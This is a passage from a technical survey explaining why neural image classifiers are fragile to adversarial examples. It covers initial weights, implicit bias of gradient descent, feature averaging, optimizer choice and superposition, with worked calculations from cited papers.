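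Only the first layer has to be random. The later layers can have any width, depth and weights, as long as those weights are independent of the first layer's. ReLU is not an odd function, so balance needs a separate proof for ReLU networks. Daniely shows that in random ReLU networks of fixed depth, each sign very probably covers at least a $1/\log d$ fraction of the sphere, which is enough for a similar but weaker guarantee.

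The convolutional version is less informative about ordinary image networks than its title suggests, because $d$ counts the values at each position and a colour photograph has only three per pixel, too few for a useful guarantee. The theorem is more informative about networks that first cut an image into large separate patches. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, $d$ is 768. For a 224 × 224 image and $\tau = 12$, the guaranteed distance is between 3.1% and 43% of the image's length, depending on how much the patches differ.

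### Weights that training never changes

Results for random weights may not apply to trained networks, because training adjusts the weights to the data and the layers are no longer independent. Daniely and Schacham tested networks trained to tell odd digits from even ones. For images of length 28, they usually found a change a few units long that altered the network's answer. This shows that the trained networks were fragile too, but their fragility could have had other causes.

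Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that training can leave part of the starting weights unchanged. When gradient descent updates a first-layer neuron, it adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to that neuron's weights. If all the training inputs lie in a flat subspace, as points in a room might all lie on the floor, then every update lies in it too, and the part of the weights at right angles to the subspace keeps its random starting value. This part has no effect on the network's output for ordinary test images, because they also lie in the subspace, but an attacker can alter an image so that it no longer does.

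In their network, training changes only the first layer. Let $m$ be the number of hidden neurons, $k$ the number active for a given image, and $\ell$ the number of dimensions that the data do not cover. With probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$, the part of the gradient that points out of the subspace has length at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

Melamed and colleagues found that 216 of CIFAR10's 3,072 principal components, the directions in which images vary most, account for 95% of the variance. If the images lay exactly in those 216 dimensions, $\ell$ would be 2,856. With half the neurons active, the bound is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.93 / 2}$, or about 0.48. A matching upper bound is 0.96, so training would leave the gradient in the other 2,856 directions about as large as in an untrained network.

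A gradient of this size does not explain all the fragility of real networks. Suppose training has raised the output for some image to 5, where the loss is below 0.01. At a steady gradient of 0.48, the attacker needs a change of length about 10 to bring the output to zero, and the image itself has length 55. For an image of medium brightness, that change is about 24 brightness levels per value. The ordinary CIFAR10 network of Ilyas and colleagues failed completely at about two levels per value.

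Melamed and colleagues also proved that a change out of the subspace can reverse the label, and that the same direction works for every image if its sign is chosen to suit the current label. The proof requires $\ell$ to be at least $32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$. With the CIFAR10 figures, this allows at most eight hidden neurons, so the theorem establishes the mechanism but does not cover networks of practical size.

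Real images lie only approximately in a subspace. The other 5% of CIFAR10's variance is spread over the remaining 2,856 directions, where the average variance is about 250 times smaller than in the main 216. Training does change the weights along these directions, but probably slowly. The directions may also contain useful information. In the two-coordinate example of Ilyas and colleagues, the most accurate classifier has a weight of 40 on the coordinate that varies least. A large gradient outside the main subspace could therefore be learned rather than left over from the initial weights.

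Checking whether attacks transfer between networks helps to separate these possibilities. Two networks with independent starting weights have unrelated leftover weights, so an attack that exploits those of one network should rarely fool the other. Leftover weights are therefore a plausible source of the examples Nakkiran found, which fool a single network, but a poor explanation for attacks that transfer.

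### The dimpled manifold model

A related account gives training a more active role. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, start, like Tanay and Griffin, from a thin sheet of natural images, or *manifold*, which may be curved. They propose that training has two phases:

1. In the *clinging* phase, which is usually fast, the decision boundary moves from its random starting position until it lies close to the whole sheet.
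2. In the slower *dimpling* phase, the boundary bends slightly, passing just below the images of one class and just above those of the other.

Shallow dimples are enough if the network's output changes steeply at right angles to the sheet, so training favours steep gradients in that direction. An attacker can then cross the boundary with a short step off the sheet. The step looks like noise because it does not lead towards real images of the other class.

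Shamir and colleagues could watch both phases directly when they trained small networks on points in two or three dimensions. For a large network on CIFAR10, they found that the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. They also estimated the sheet near each image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. They then split PGD's changes into a part along the sheet and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles was almost enough by itself to change the label. The part along the sheet had little effect on the output but changed the image in a way a person could recognize, such as starting to open the loops of an 8 to turn it into a 2.

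The theorem of Melamed and colleagues supports the model's claim about steep gradients for a flat sheet, but for a different reason. In the theorem, the steepness comes from the initial weights, whereas Shamir and colleagues argue that it develops during training. Their CIFAR10 measurement suggests that both contribute. The boundary was already close to the images before training, as the results on random networks would predict, but it moved closer during training, which unchanged weights alone could not explain.

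The dimpled manifold model also offers a geometric explanation for the experiment in which a network learned real classes from images that looked mislabelled. The attack moves each image across the first network's boundary. According to the model, the boundary of a new network trained on the moved images first settles close to this shifted sheet, then forms dimples back towards the original images, and so ends up nearly the same as the first network's boundary. But this reasoning should apply to any successful attack, and a new network trained on images from Nakkiran's attack learned almost nothing about the true classes. Shamir and colleagues leave transfer as the main open problem, though they hope the shared shape of the sheet will help explain it.

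### Lazy training

The effect of the initial weights also depends on how far training moves them. In *lazy training*, they barely move, and the network behaves like its starting version plus a small correction. Dohmatob and Bietti compared lazy training with other kinds of training in the same setting as their trade-off between error and sensitivity, where a network with one hidden layer learns a quadratic function from unlimited data with Gaussian inputs. They measured sensitivity by the average squared length of the gradient, which for small budgets is closely related to the change an attacker can cause. In the table, the true function has a sensitivity of 1, and always answering zero gives a test error of 1. The values are for very wide networks with quadratic activation functions.

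| Kind of training | What training changes | Test error | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The hidden weights, without restriction | 0 | 1 |
| Random features | Only the output weights | $1-\alpha^2$ | $\alpha^2$ |
| Neural tangent | A linear correction to the hidden weights, with the starting network's output left out | 0 | 1 |
| Lazy | The same correction, added to the starting network's output | 0 | 1 plus that of the starting network |

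The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the random hidden weights suit the function. A random-feature network with poorly matched weights is less sensitive than the true function only because it has failed to learn most of that function. Full training removes the influence of the starting weights, so the network can end up more or less sensitive than it began, depending on the function.

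In lazy training, the network inherits fragility from its starting weights. According to the theorem, the starting network adds its own sensitivity but, on average, no test error. How much it adds depends on how large the starting weights are relative to the true function. For the two settings that Dohmatob and Bietti simulated with 450 inputs, the formula gives about 1 for small starting weights and about 450 for large ones.

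They report simulations that match the theorem, but its two claims are hard to reconcile when the test error is zero. The network and the target are both quadratic functions. If their average squared difference over Gaussian inputs is zero, they are the same function and have the same gradients, so there can be no extra sensitivity. Their result for lazy training of the output weights alone does not have this problem, because the starting weights add to both test error and sensitivity if training stops before the best fit, and to neither if it reaches the best fit. Extra sensitivity without extra test error is still possible when the data leave some directions uncovered, as in the subspace setting of Melamed and colleagues, but Gaussian data cover every direction.

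### Changing the starting weights

If the starting weights contribute to fragility, making them smaller should make the trained network more robust. In the subspace setting, Melamed and colleagues proved that the gradient outside the data shrinks in proportion to the starting scale. Reducing the variance of the starting weights from $1/d$ to $1/(2d^2)$ limits this gradient to $1/\sqrt{d}$. For the CIFAR10 figures, the gradient is then at most 0.018, compared with at least 0.48 at the usual scale.

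L2 regularization, or weight decay, has a similar effect. It multiplies the leftover weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, and training on the data does not restore them. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, they shrink to about a hundredth of their starting size in 92,000 steps. This may be a second reason, besides reduced overfitting, why stronger weight decay made Tanay and Griffin's digit network harder to fool. However, leftover weights can explain at most part of the vulnerability to adversarial examples, since image networks trained for a long time with weight decay are still easy to fool.

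Melamed and colleagues divided the starting weights of a three-layer network's first layer by various factors, trained it on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, and attacked 200 digits with PGD. With smaller starting weights, attacks needed larger changes to succeed, both when confined to directions outside the data and when unrestricted. Attacks within the 32 dimensions were almost unaffected. This is good evidence that initial weights contribute to adversarial examples, because shrinking them had an effect only where the theory predicted one. However, reducing the digits to 32 dimensions made them fit a subspace exactly, which gives weights left over from initialization more influence than they would have with unmodified images.

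Whether depth makes a network more or less sensitive can depend on the scale of its starting weights. *Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compares common schemes for setting the variance of these weights under lazy training, in which the weights stay close to their starting values. LeCun initialization sets the variance to one divided by the number of inputs to each neuron, and He initialization doubles it to make up for the half of the signal that ReLUs block. The paper's upper bound on sensitivity falls exponentially with depth under LeCun initialization but grows under He initialization, and experiments with fully connected networks of 2 to 10 layers showed the same trends. Networks with one hidden layer whose weights started much smaller and moved far during training were considerably less sensitive than lazy ones.

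These results provide little evidence about attacks, because Zhu and colleagues measured the average change in output under small random perturbations. Under LeCun initialization, each extra layer roughly halves the mean square of the signal, so a deep network's output becomes less sensitive partly because it becomes smaller. Smaller outputs alone do not make a label harder to reverse, as in Li and colleagues' test of weight decay. Zhu and colleagues also note that deep networks with LeCun initialization are difficult to train.

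Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, measured the success of actual attacks. They worked mainly with graph neural networks, which classify items by their links to other items, such as scientific papers by their citations. They also proved an upper bound on the damage an attack can do. The bound rises with the size of the starting weights and the number of passes through the training data. In its basic version, it doubles once per layer on each pass, so for a two-layer network it grows about a millionfold in ten passes. This makes the bound too loose to predict anything, though they note that it grows much more slowly when training steps are small.

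Their experiments are more informative. On two citation datasets, larger variance in the starting weights led to more successful attacks, with differences of 5 to 15 percentage points when the attacker could alter 30% or 40% of the links. During training, accuracy under attack rose and then fell, while accuracy on unaltered data levelled off. Stopping at the peak would therefore have improved robustness with little loss of accuracy on unaltered data.

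The largest effect was in an ordinary network trained on MNIST. Ennadir and colleagues compared four initialization schemes that gave similar accuracy on clean digits. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.1, the best scheme was about 60 percentage points more accurate than the worst. Because clean accuracy was similar, the more robust networks had not simply learned less. But the schemes differ in both the distribution and the scale of the weights, so this comparison alone cannot show which was responsible.

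## What gradient descent tends to learn

Shrinking the starting weights makes a network harder to fool, but mainly in directions that the training data do not cover. In directions the data do cover, fragility depends on how training changes the weights. A large network has many weight settings that fit the same training examples, and some are far more robust than others. The *implicit bias* of a training method is its tendency to reach one kind of setting rather than another. Theorists first studied implicit bias to explain why very large networks do well on new data, and have since proved that it can produce a fragile network even when a robust one exists.

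### Margin maximization

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no offset at the output, doubling all the weights and offsets multiplies the output by four but doesn't change the predicted labels. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, training can therefore keep lowering the loss by enlarging the weights. The weights grow without limit, and only their proportions affect the predicted labels.

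Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, start from a theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky about these proportions. It covers gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and losses such as cross-entropy for two classes. Write $N(x_i)$ for the network's output on training example $i$, and $y_i$ for its label, +1 or −1. The proportions of the weights $\theta$ then approach a solution of

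$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i N(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i$$

"Solution" here means a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum (the KKT conditions), which may not be the best point overall. Training thus favours the smallest weights that still give every example a clear output.

In a linear classifier, keeping the weights small promotes robustness. The L2 distance from an example to the boundary is the size of the classifier's output divided by the length of the weight vector, so for a fixed output on the nearest example, the smallest weights put the boundary as far from it as possible. In a network with a hidden layer, the total size of the weights no longer determines this distance.

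A small case from Vardi and colleagues shows the difference. The training set has $d$ examples, half labeled positive and half negative. Example $i$ has the value $\sqrt{d}$ in coordinate $i$ and zero elsewhere. Each of the two networks below has one hidden neuron per example and outputs exactly +1 on every positive example and −1 on every negative one.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of neuron $i$ | $2x_i/d$ | $x_i/d$ |
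| Offset of each neuron | −1 | 0 |
| L2 change for $d = 3{,}072$ | Withstands any below 27.7 | Fails at 2.83 |

Network B has smaller weights, so it does better on the margin problem. But each example leaves all the other neurons exactly at their thresholds, where any increase in their input activates them. An attacker who adds $4/\sqrt{d}$ to every coordinate that belongs to a negative example activates $d/2$ neurons at once. Each lowers the output by $4/d$, so together they take it from 1 to −1. In network A, the offset keeps those neurons off until a coordinate exceeds $\sqrt{d}/2$.

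### Robust networks that training misses

Vardi and colleagues proved that this happens for a class of datasets in which the $m$ training examples have length $\sqrt{d}$ and are nearly at right angles to one another, and a fixed share of them has each label. A network with one hidden layer can classify all the examples correctly and withstand changes of nearly $\sqrt{d}/4$, but every network that satisfies the margin conditions fails under a change of order $\sqrt{d/m}$.

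The harmful change points along the sum of the positive examples minus the sum of the negative ones. Apart from its sign, the change is the same for every training example and every network that training might reach, whatever the network's width or starting weights. This could explain why attacks made for one network also work on others, which leftover starting weights cannot explain.

The theorem covers only the training examples themselves, and it allows at most about $d/3$ of them, or about $\sqrt{d}$ if they point in random directions. In experiments with up to 1,000 dimensions, Vardi and colleagues used as many as $d^{1.5}$ examples. At least 92% of these lay within 10% of the smallest output, and one small change reversed the labels of that entire group. The results were almost the same for widths from 100 to 8,000 neurons. However, to approach the theoretical limit, they trained the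 networks until the loss fell below $10^{-30}$, far beyond normal practice.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new examples and larger datasets. Its $d$-dimensional data form $k$ clusters, each with one label, whose centres have length $\sqrt{d}$ and are nearly at right angles to each other. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of at most 1. A training set of $k\ln^2 d$ examples, or about 64 per cluster in 3,072 dimensions, is enough for the trained network to classify almost all new examples correctly, even if it has far more weights than examples. A network exists that withstands input changes of size $\sqrt{d}/8$, but the trained one fails under changes of order $\sqrt{d/k}$.

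The data do not cause this failure. When the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is just as accurate on new data, and an attacker needs a change of order $\sqrt{d}$ to fool it.

### Feature averaging

These theorems describe where training ends up after unlimited time. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, followed gradient descent step by step and worked out what each neuron learns. They generate each example as follows:

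1. Pick one of $k$ clusters at random.
2. Set the label to +1 if the cluster belongs to the positive group $J_+$, and to −1 if it belongs to the negative group $J_-$.
3. Take the cluster's centre $\mu_j$ and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to every coordinate.

The cluster centres have length $\sqrt{d}$ and are exactly at right angles to one another, and the two groups are similar in size. The clusters might be cats, dogs, cars and trucks, labelled only "animal" or "vehicle". Half of the hidden neurons add to the output and half subtract from it. Gradient descent trains only the hidden layer, starting from very small random weights.

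Li and colleagues proved that the weights of every adding neuron become nearly proportional to the sum of the positive centres, and those of every subtracting neuron to the sum of the negative centres. Apart from a constant factor, the network then computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j \in J_+}\mu_j \cdot x\Big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j \in J_-}\mu_j \cdot x\Big)$$

In *feature averaging*, one neuron responds to the average of several distinct features, although separate neurons could respond to each. The resulting network classifies almost all clean examples correctly, but its robust accuracy is close to zero for a perturbation budget of order $\sqrt{d/k}$.

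Averaging happens because each training step changes a neuron's weights by adding multiples of the examples that activate it. All the positive clusters have the same label, so the loss does not push an adding neuron to respond to one and ignore the rest. The proof also shows that training keeps the outputs for different examples nearly equal, so the clusters contribute almost equally to the average.

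For their simulations, Li and colleagues used 10 clusters, five per label, in 3,072 dimensions. The distance to an error at the centre of a positive cluster follows in three steps:

1. The input is $\mu_1$. It has an inner product of $d$ with itself and zero with every other centre, so the output is $d$.
2. The attacker subtracts all the positive centres and adds all the negative ones, in equal small amounts. Ten vectors of length $\sqrt{d}$ at right angles add up to a vector of length $\sqrt{10d}$, so the output falls by $\sqrt{10d}$ per unit of distance.
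3. The output reaches zero at a distance of $d/\sqrt{10d} = \sqrt{d/10}$, or about 17.5.

The noise in an ordinary example has a length of about 55.4, over three times the length of this attack, but it rarely causes an error. Its component along the attack direction has a standard deviation of only 1, and an error would require a deviation of more than 17 in that direction.

A more robust classifier gives each cluster its own neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_j \cdot x - d/2)$. At a cluster's centre, only that cluster's neuron is active, and an attacker must move the input a distance of at least $\sqrt{d}/2$, or 27.7, to bring the output to zero. If two centres have opposite labels, no classifier could tolerate perturbations larger than 39.2 at both, because that is half the distance between them.

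The advantage over averaging is only a factor of 1.6 to 2.2 with ten clusters, but it grows like $\sqrt{k}$. With 100 clusters, the averaging network would fail at a perturbation of size 5.5, while the other two figures would stay the same. For noisy examples, Li and colleagues proved that the classifier with separate neurons tolerates perturbations of size $\sqrt{d}/3$, or 18.5, with a probability that approaches 1 as the dimension grows.

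### Training with finer labels

If averaging arises because many clusters share a label, giving each cluster its own label should prevent it. Li and colleagues proved that this works in their setting. A network trained on $k$ cluster labels develops neurons that each point at one cluster centre. Summing its probabilities separately over the positive and negative clusters gives a two-class classifier that tolerates input changes of order $\sqrt{d}$.

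The tolerance in the proof is $\sqrt{d}/10$, which is 5.5 in 3,072 dimensions. That is less than the averaging network's 17.5, so the theorem alone does not show an improvement for ten clusters. The experiments do. Li and colleagues trained one network on ten labels and another on two, then merged the ten outputs into two and attacked both with PGD. They did this for three tasks:

- the synthetic clusters;
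- MNIST, with the digits grouped into odd and even;
- CIFAR10, with the first five classes against the last five.

For MNIST and CIFAR10, the networks were ResNet18s trained from scratch. Ten-label training gave higher robust accuracy in all three tasks under L2 attacks and in both image tasks under L-infinity attacks.

The comparison keeps the images and the architecture the same, so it is good evidence that coarse labels contribute to fragility. It is weaker evidence that averaging is the reason, since ten labels also give the network more information about each image. Li and colleagues looked for averaging separately by retraining the last layers of a CIFAR10 network. With two labels, each neuron responded about equally to the five classes grouped under its label, while with ten labels each responded mostly to one class. Using ten labels does not remove the fragility, since ordinary CIFAR10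 networks are trained that way and are still easy to fool.

Fine labels do not guarantee robustness even in the simple cluster setting. Li and colleagues constructed a network whose score for cluster $j$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}((\mu_j + \sum_l \mu_l) \cdot x)$, where the sum runs over all the clusters on the same side as $j$. At the centre of cluster $j$, the score for $j$ is $2d$, the scores for the other clusters on its side are $d$, and the scores for clusters on the opposite side are zero. The network identifies every cluster with almost no loss. But each neuron contains the sum of its whole side, so a change of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ again reverses the two-class answer. Gradient descent could in principle have reached this network, but it finds separate features instead. This is also an effect of its implicit bias, which helps in this case.

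### A different activation function

Changing the activation function can turn the bias towards robust solutions without any new labels. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced the ReLU with a "polynomial ReLU":

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}$$

With $p = 1$, this is the ordinary ReLU. With a larger $p$ and inputs of length 1, it multiplies the ordinary response by the $(p - 1)$th power of the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $x$. A neuron then responds strongly only to inputs that point in almost the same direction as its weights.

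When the starting weights are very small, training has two phases. The neurons first turn towards certain directions while staying small, and then grow. If the training examples are exact cluster centres, a neuron in the first phase turns so as to increase the sum of $\cos^p$ over the centres that activate it. With five positive clusters, the average direction has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{5}$ with each centre. The sums are then:

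| $p$ | Neuron points at the average | Neuron points at one centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 1 |

An ordinary ReLU neuron does best by averaging, while a neuron with $p \geq 3$ does best by specializing. With 10 clusters and 3,072 dimensions, the classifier built from specialized neurons tolerates perturbations of size up to about 39.2, compared with 17.5 for the averaging classifier.

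Min and Vidal proved these tolerances for classifiers they constructed by hand, and proved the early preference for each direction on noise-free data. They conjectured that full training arrives at these classifiers, and their simulations supported this. Li and colleagues later proved the half of the conjecture about ordinary ReLUs in a slightly different setting.

Polynomial ReLUs also improved robustness when Min and Vidal trained networks to separate odd from even MNIST digits, and clean accuracy rose slightly. But the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the gain. The hidden layer responded in more varied ways to different images, and Min and Vidal suggest that this caused the gain.

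### Simplicity bias

Averaging is one case of a broader tendency to learn the simplest rule that fits the data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a classifier needs to separate the classes using only that feature. In one of their datasets, one feature needs a single straight cut, while the classes alternate in five bands along several others.

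The trained networks relied entirely on the simplest feature. Scrambling that feature reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex features made no difference. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined this tendency rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

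Simplicity bias causes adversarial examples only when the simple feature is also the fragile one. In the cluster data, the simple feature is fragile because a single flat boundary separates the classes but runs close to every cluster. A simple feature with a wide gap between the classes would make the network robust. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR example, the simple feature was no more fragile than the true rule.

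### How vulnerability changes during training

Longer training can make a network more or less vulnerable to adversarial examples. Stopping early reduced vulnerability in experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues and by Nakkiran, but it should help less on the cluster data. There, Li and colleagues' theorem applies after a number of steps roughly equal to one divided by the step size, and the network then stays in the averaging state for a very long time.

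Even when training heads towards the most robust solution, it may take too long to get there. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) studied a network with two ReLU neurons, trained on one point from each class, at −1 and +1. The most robust boundary is at 0. Once both points are classified correctly, gradient descent moves the boundary towards 0, but the remaining distance after $t$ steps shrinks only at a rate of $1/\ln t$.

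Convergence is slow because the boundary's position is a fraction whose numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, while its denominator grows with the weights, at the rate of $\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of training steps. Halving the boundary's distance from its final position therefore requires squaring the number of steps. The distance remaining after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps to halve, and about a trillion to halve again. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, since they can contain this small one as a part, but they did not prove it.

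### Optimizer and learning rate

Most of these theorems concern plain gradient descent, but many engineers train with Adam, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. Weights with small gradients then move about as far as weights with large ones. If Adam used only the current gradient, it would reduce to *sign gradient descent*, in which every weight moves by the same amount at each step.

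In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) trained networks on seven datasets with SGD, Adam and RMSProp. The networks had similar accuracy on clean data, but those trained with SGD were much more robust to random noise and to L2 and L-infinity attacks.

"Understanding the Robustness Difference Between Stochastic Gradient Descent and Adaptive Gradient Methods" traces this difference to image patterns that hardly affect accuracy, such as faint, rapid changes in brightness. Removing these patterns from the training images left accuracy on normal test images almost unchanged, but networks trained with Adam or RMSProp were sensitive to changes in them. Plain gradient descent barely adjusts the weights on these patterns because their gradients are small, whereas Adam enlarges those adjustments.

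*Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports a similar result for a linear problem. As the dimension rose, the adaptive method's solution became less robust to both L2 and L-infinity attacks, while the SGD solution did not. The adaptive solution is vulnerable to L-infinity attacks even though its largest weight is small, because the effect of these attacks depends on the sum of the absolute weights, and spreading weight over many inputs makes this sum large. Neither method found the most robust solution, which uses a single input.

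For spurious features, the ranking reverses. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared SGD with Adam on datasets in which a simple feature goes with the label but a more complex one is more reliable:

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits with a coloured corner patch, colours swapped at test time | 66.6% | 86% |
| MNIST digit above a CIFAR10 vehicle, accuracy on the worst-classified group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
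| The same, after retraining the last layer on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |

In the second task, the digit matches the label 95% of the time and the vehicle always does. Adam also did better on the worst-classified groups in four standard datasets of photographs and text. A bias towards simple rules can help on data like the training set, so Vasudeva and colleagues do not conclude that Adam is always better.

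The two sets of results are compatible because a spurious feature is not necessarily fragile. If Adam gives more weight to features with weak gradients, it will learn both valid, complex features and faint patterns that an attacker can reverse.

In one of Vasudeva and colleagues' models, the positive class consists of two clusters. They proved that gradient flow aligns all the adding neurons with the average of the two, while sign gradient descent aligns different neurons with different clusters. If such feature averaging were the main weakness of image networks, Adam should make them more robust, but Ma and colleagues found that it makes them less robust.

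What gradient descent learns also depends on the step size. In Li and colleagues' simulations, averaging occurred only when the learning rate was small. An earlier proof that gradient descent finds the direction with the largest margin under attack, in adversarial training of linear classifiers, needed steps that shrink exponentially with $\sqrt{d}$. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) analyses the same bias for larger steps and proves faster convergence. On the cluster data, Li and colleagues found that adversarial training also pushed neurons towards separate features, but it did so less cleanly than ten-label training and left the networks slightly less robust.

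### How far the theory reaches

Some of the theorems' conditions seem to be needed only for the proofs. With ten clusters at right angles and a noise level of 1, Frei and colleagues' condition holds only above about 50 million dimensions. Li and colleagues require the dimension $d$ to be at least of order $k^{10}$, which is 10 billion for ten clusters if the hidden constant is 1. Their simulations still showed averaging with 3,072 dimensions. Averaging also persisted with up to 50,000 training examples, with stronger or weaker noise, and with centres of unequal length.

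Requiring small starting weights is a real restriction, because averaging weakened when Li and colleagues simulated training with larger ones. The margin theorems of Vardi and Frei allow any starting weights, but they describe a limit that ordinary training may never approach.

The requirement that clusters lie at right angles is harder to assess. Li and colleagues relaxed it only slightly, to a cosine of 0.009 between centres, and images of different classes can have a much larger cosine. Their direct evidence of averaging in real data comes from features that a trained network had already extracted, where the classes are better separated. An attacker changes pixels rather than these features, and the theorems all cover networks with a single hidden layer, so they don't show how the earlier layers of a deep network contribute to its vulnerability.

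A rough calculation also suggests that averaging is too weak to explain all the fragility of image networks. In the cluster model, an attack must change the input by $1/\sqrt{k}$ of its length. A CIFAR10 image of medium brightness has a length of about 27.7 on a 0-to-1 scale, and an L2 change of 0.25 fooled Ilyas and colleagues' ordinary network on nearly every image. The cluster model would need about 12,000 clusters to be this fragile. Subtracting the average image first roughly halves the length, which reduces the number of clusters needed to about 3,000. But CIFAR10 images have 3,072 dimensions, which allow at most 3,072 directions at right angles, and the theorems require far fewer clusters than dimensions.

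## Storing more features than there are dimensions

The cluster models give every feature a direction at right angles to all the others, but a real network may need to store more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. ResNet-18, for example, computes scores for ImageNet's 1,000 classes from a layer of 512 values. The directions for different features then have to overlap, and an attacker can exploit the overlaps.

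### Superposition and interference

Suppose a layer represents each feature $i$ by a direction $v_i$ of length 1. If an input contains an amount $a_i$ of each feature, the layer's activity is the sum $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. With more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles. The features are in *superposition* if later layers can still recover the amounts approximately. To read feature $j$, a later layer projects $h$ onto $v_j$:

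$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the correct reading. The sum is *interference*, the error that other features add because their directions overlap with $v_j$. This error is usually small on ordinary inputs, because most features are absent from any one image and a ReLU with a negative offset can filter out the little that remains. An attacker can add a small amount of many features, choosing their signs so that the errors all have the same sign and add up.

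A network that stores three features in two dimensions can give a wrong answer after a small change to one of them. Let $v_1 = (1, 0)$, $v_2 = (0, 1)$ and $v_3 = (-0.71, 0.71)$, and let the network output the feature with the highest reading. An input with 0.5 of feature 1, 0.4 of feature 2 and none of feature 3 gives $h = (0.5, 0.4)$, so the network correctly outputs 1. If an attacker adds 0.1 of feature 3, $h$ moves to $(0.43, 0.47)$ and the output changes to 2. The amounts of features 1 and 2 have not changed, so the correct output is still 1.

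### Toy models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed the link to adversarial examples. They were mainly trying to explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Their toy model squeezes a list of features $x$ into a smaller hidden layer and tries to reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Without superposition, the combined weights from all the inputs to the first output are $(1, 0, 0, 0, \dots)$. With superposition, they look more like $(1, \epsilon, -\epsilon, \epsilon, \dots)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small overlap, so an attacker can alter the first output by changing any input with a nonzero weight. More data would not help, because the best solution when features are rare includes some interference.

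Suppose 100 directions of length 1 are spread evenly over 20 dimensions. The squared overlaps of one direction with all 100, including itself, add up to 100/20 = 5. Before the ReLU filters anything, an L2 change of length $\lambda$ can therefore move one reading by $\sqrt{5}\lambda$, or about $2.2\lambda$, compared with $\lambda$ if the directions didn't overlap.

Elhage and colleagues limited attacks to 10% of the average input length. As superposition formed, vulnerability more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much superposition explains adversarial vulnerability in real networks. They briefly tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition but eliminated it only when the attacks reached 80% of the input's length.

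Gorton and Lewis extended these experiments with 100 features and 20 hidden units. They trained 30 models and varied superposition by changing how often each feature appeared in the data, from always to 10% of the time, since rarer features interfere less often when packed together. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the model had arranged its features in opposite pairs. Changing how often features appear also changes the test data, so the models differed in more than superposition.

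The reverse intervention, training models on equal parts clean and attacked inputs, avoids that problem. It reduced both the number of features per dimension at a given level of sparsity and the models' vulnerability. In one pair of models examined closely, the ordinary model had twice as much interference on average as the robust one. Robust models were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted, which suggests that the arrangement of the feature directions matters as well as their number.

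Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, replicated the second result at four levels of sparsity and found that adversarially trained models drop more features. Elimadi then built data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, meant to represent robust and non-robust features. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features every time. But the setup nearly guarantees this outcome. Weak features never exceed 0.2, and an attack budget of 10% of the average input length is roughly 1, so the attacker can erase or fake any weak feature. The model also reconstructs its input instead of predicting a label, so the weak features don't meet Ilyas and colleagues' definition of non-robust features.

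### A formula for the attack

Stevinson and colleagues worked out which attack superposition should favour. In their synthetic task, each of $k$ classes has its own group of inputs, and the correct answer is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. A linear network compresses the inputs into $m$ dimensions, $h = W_e x$, and computes the score of class $c$ as $w_c \cdot h$. A change $\delta$ to the input shifts the gap between the scores of classes $t$ and $s$ by $\delta \cdot W_e^\top(w_t - w_s)$. For a given L2 budget, this is largest when

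$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

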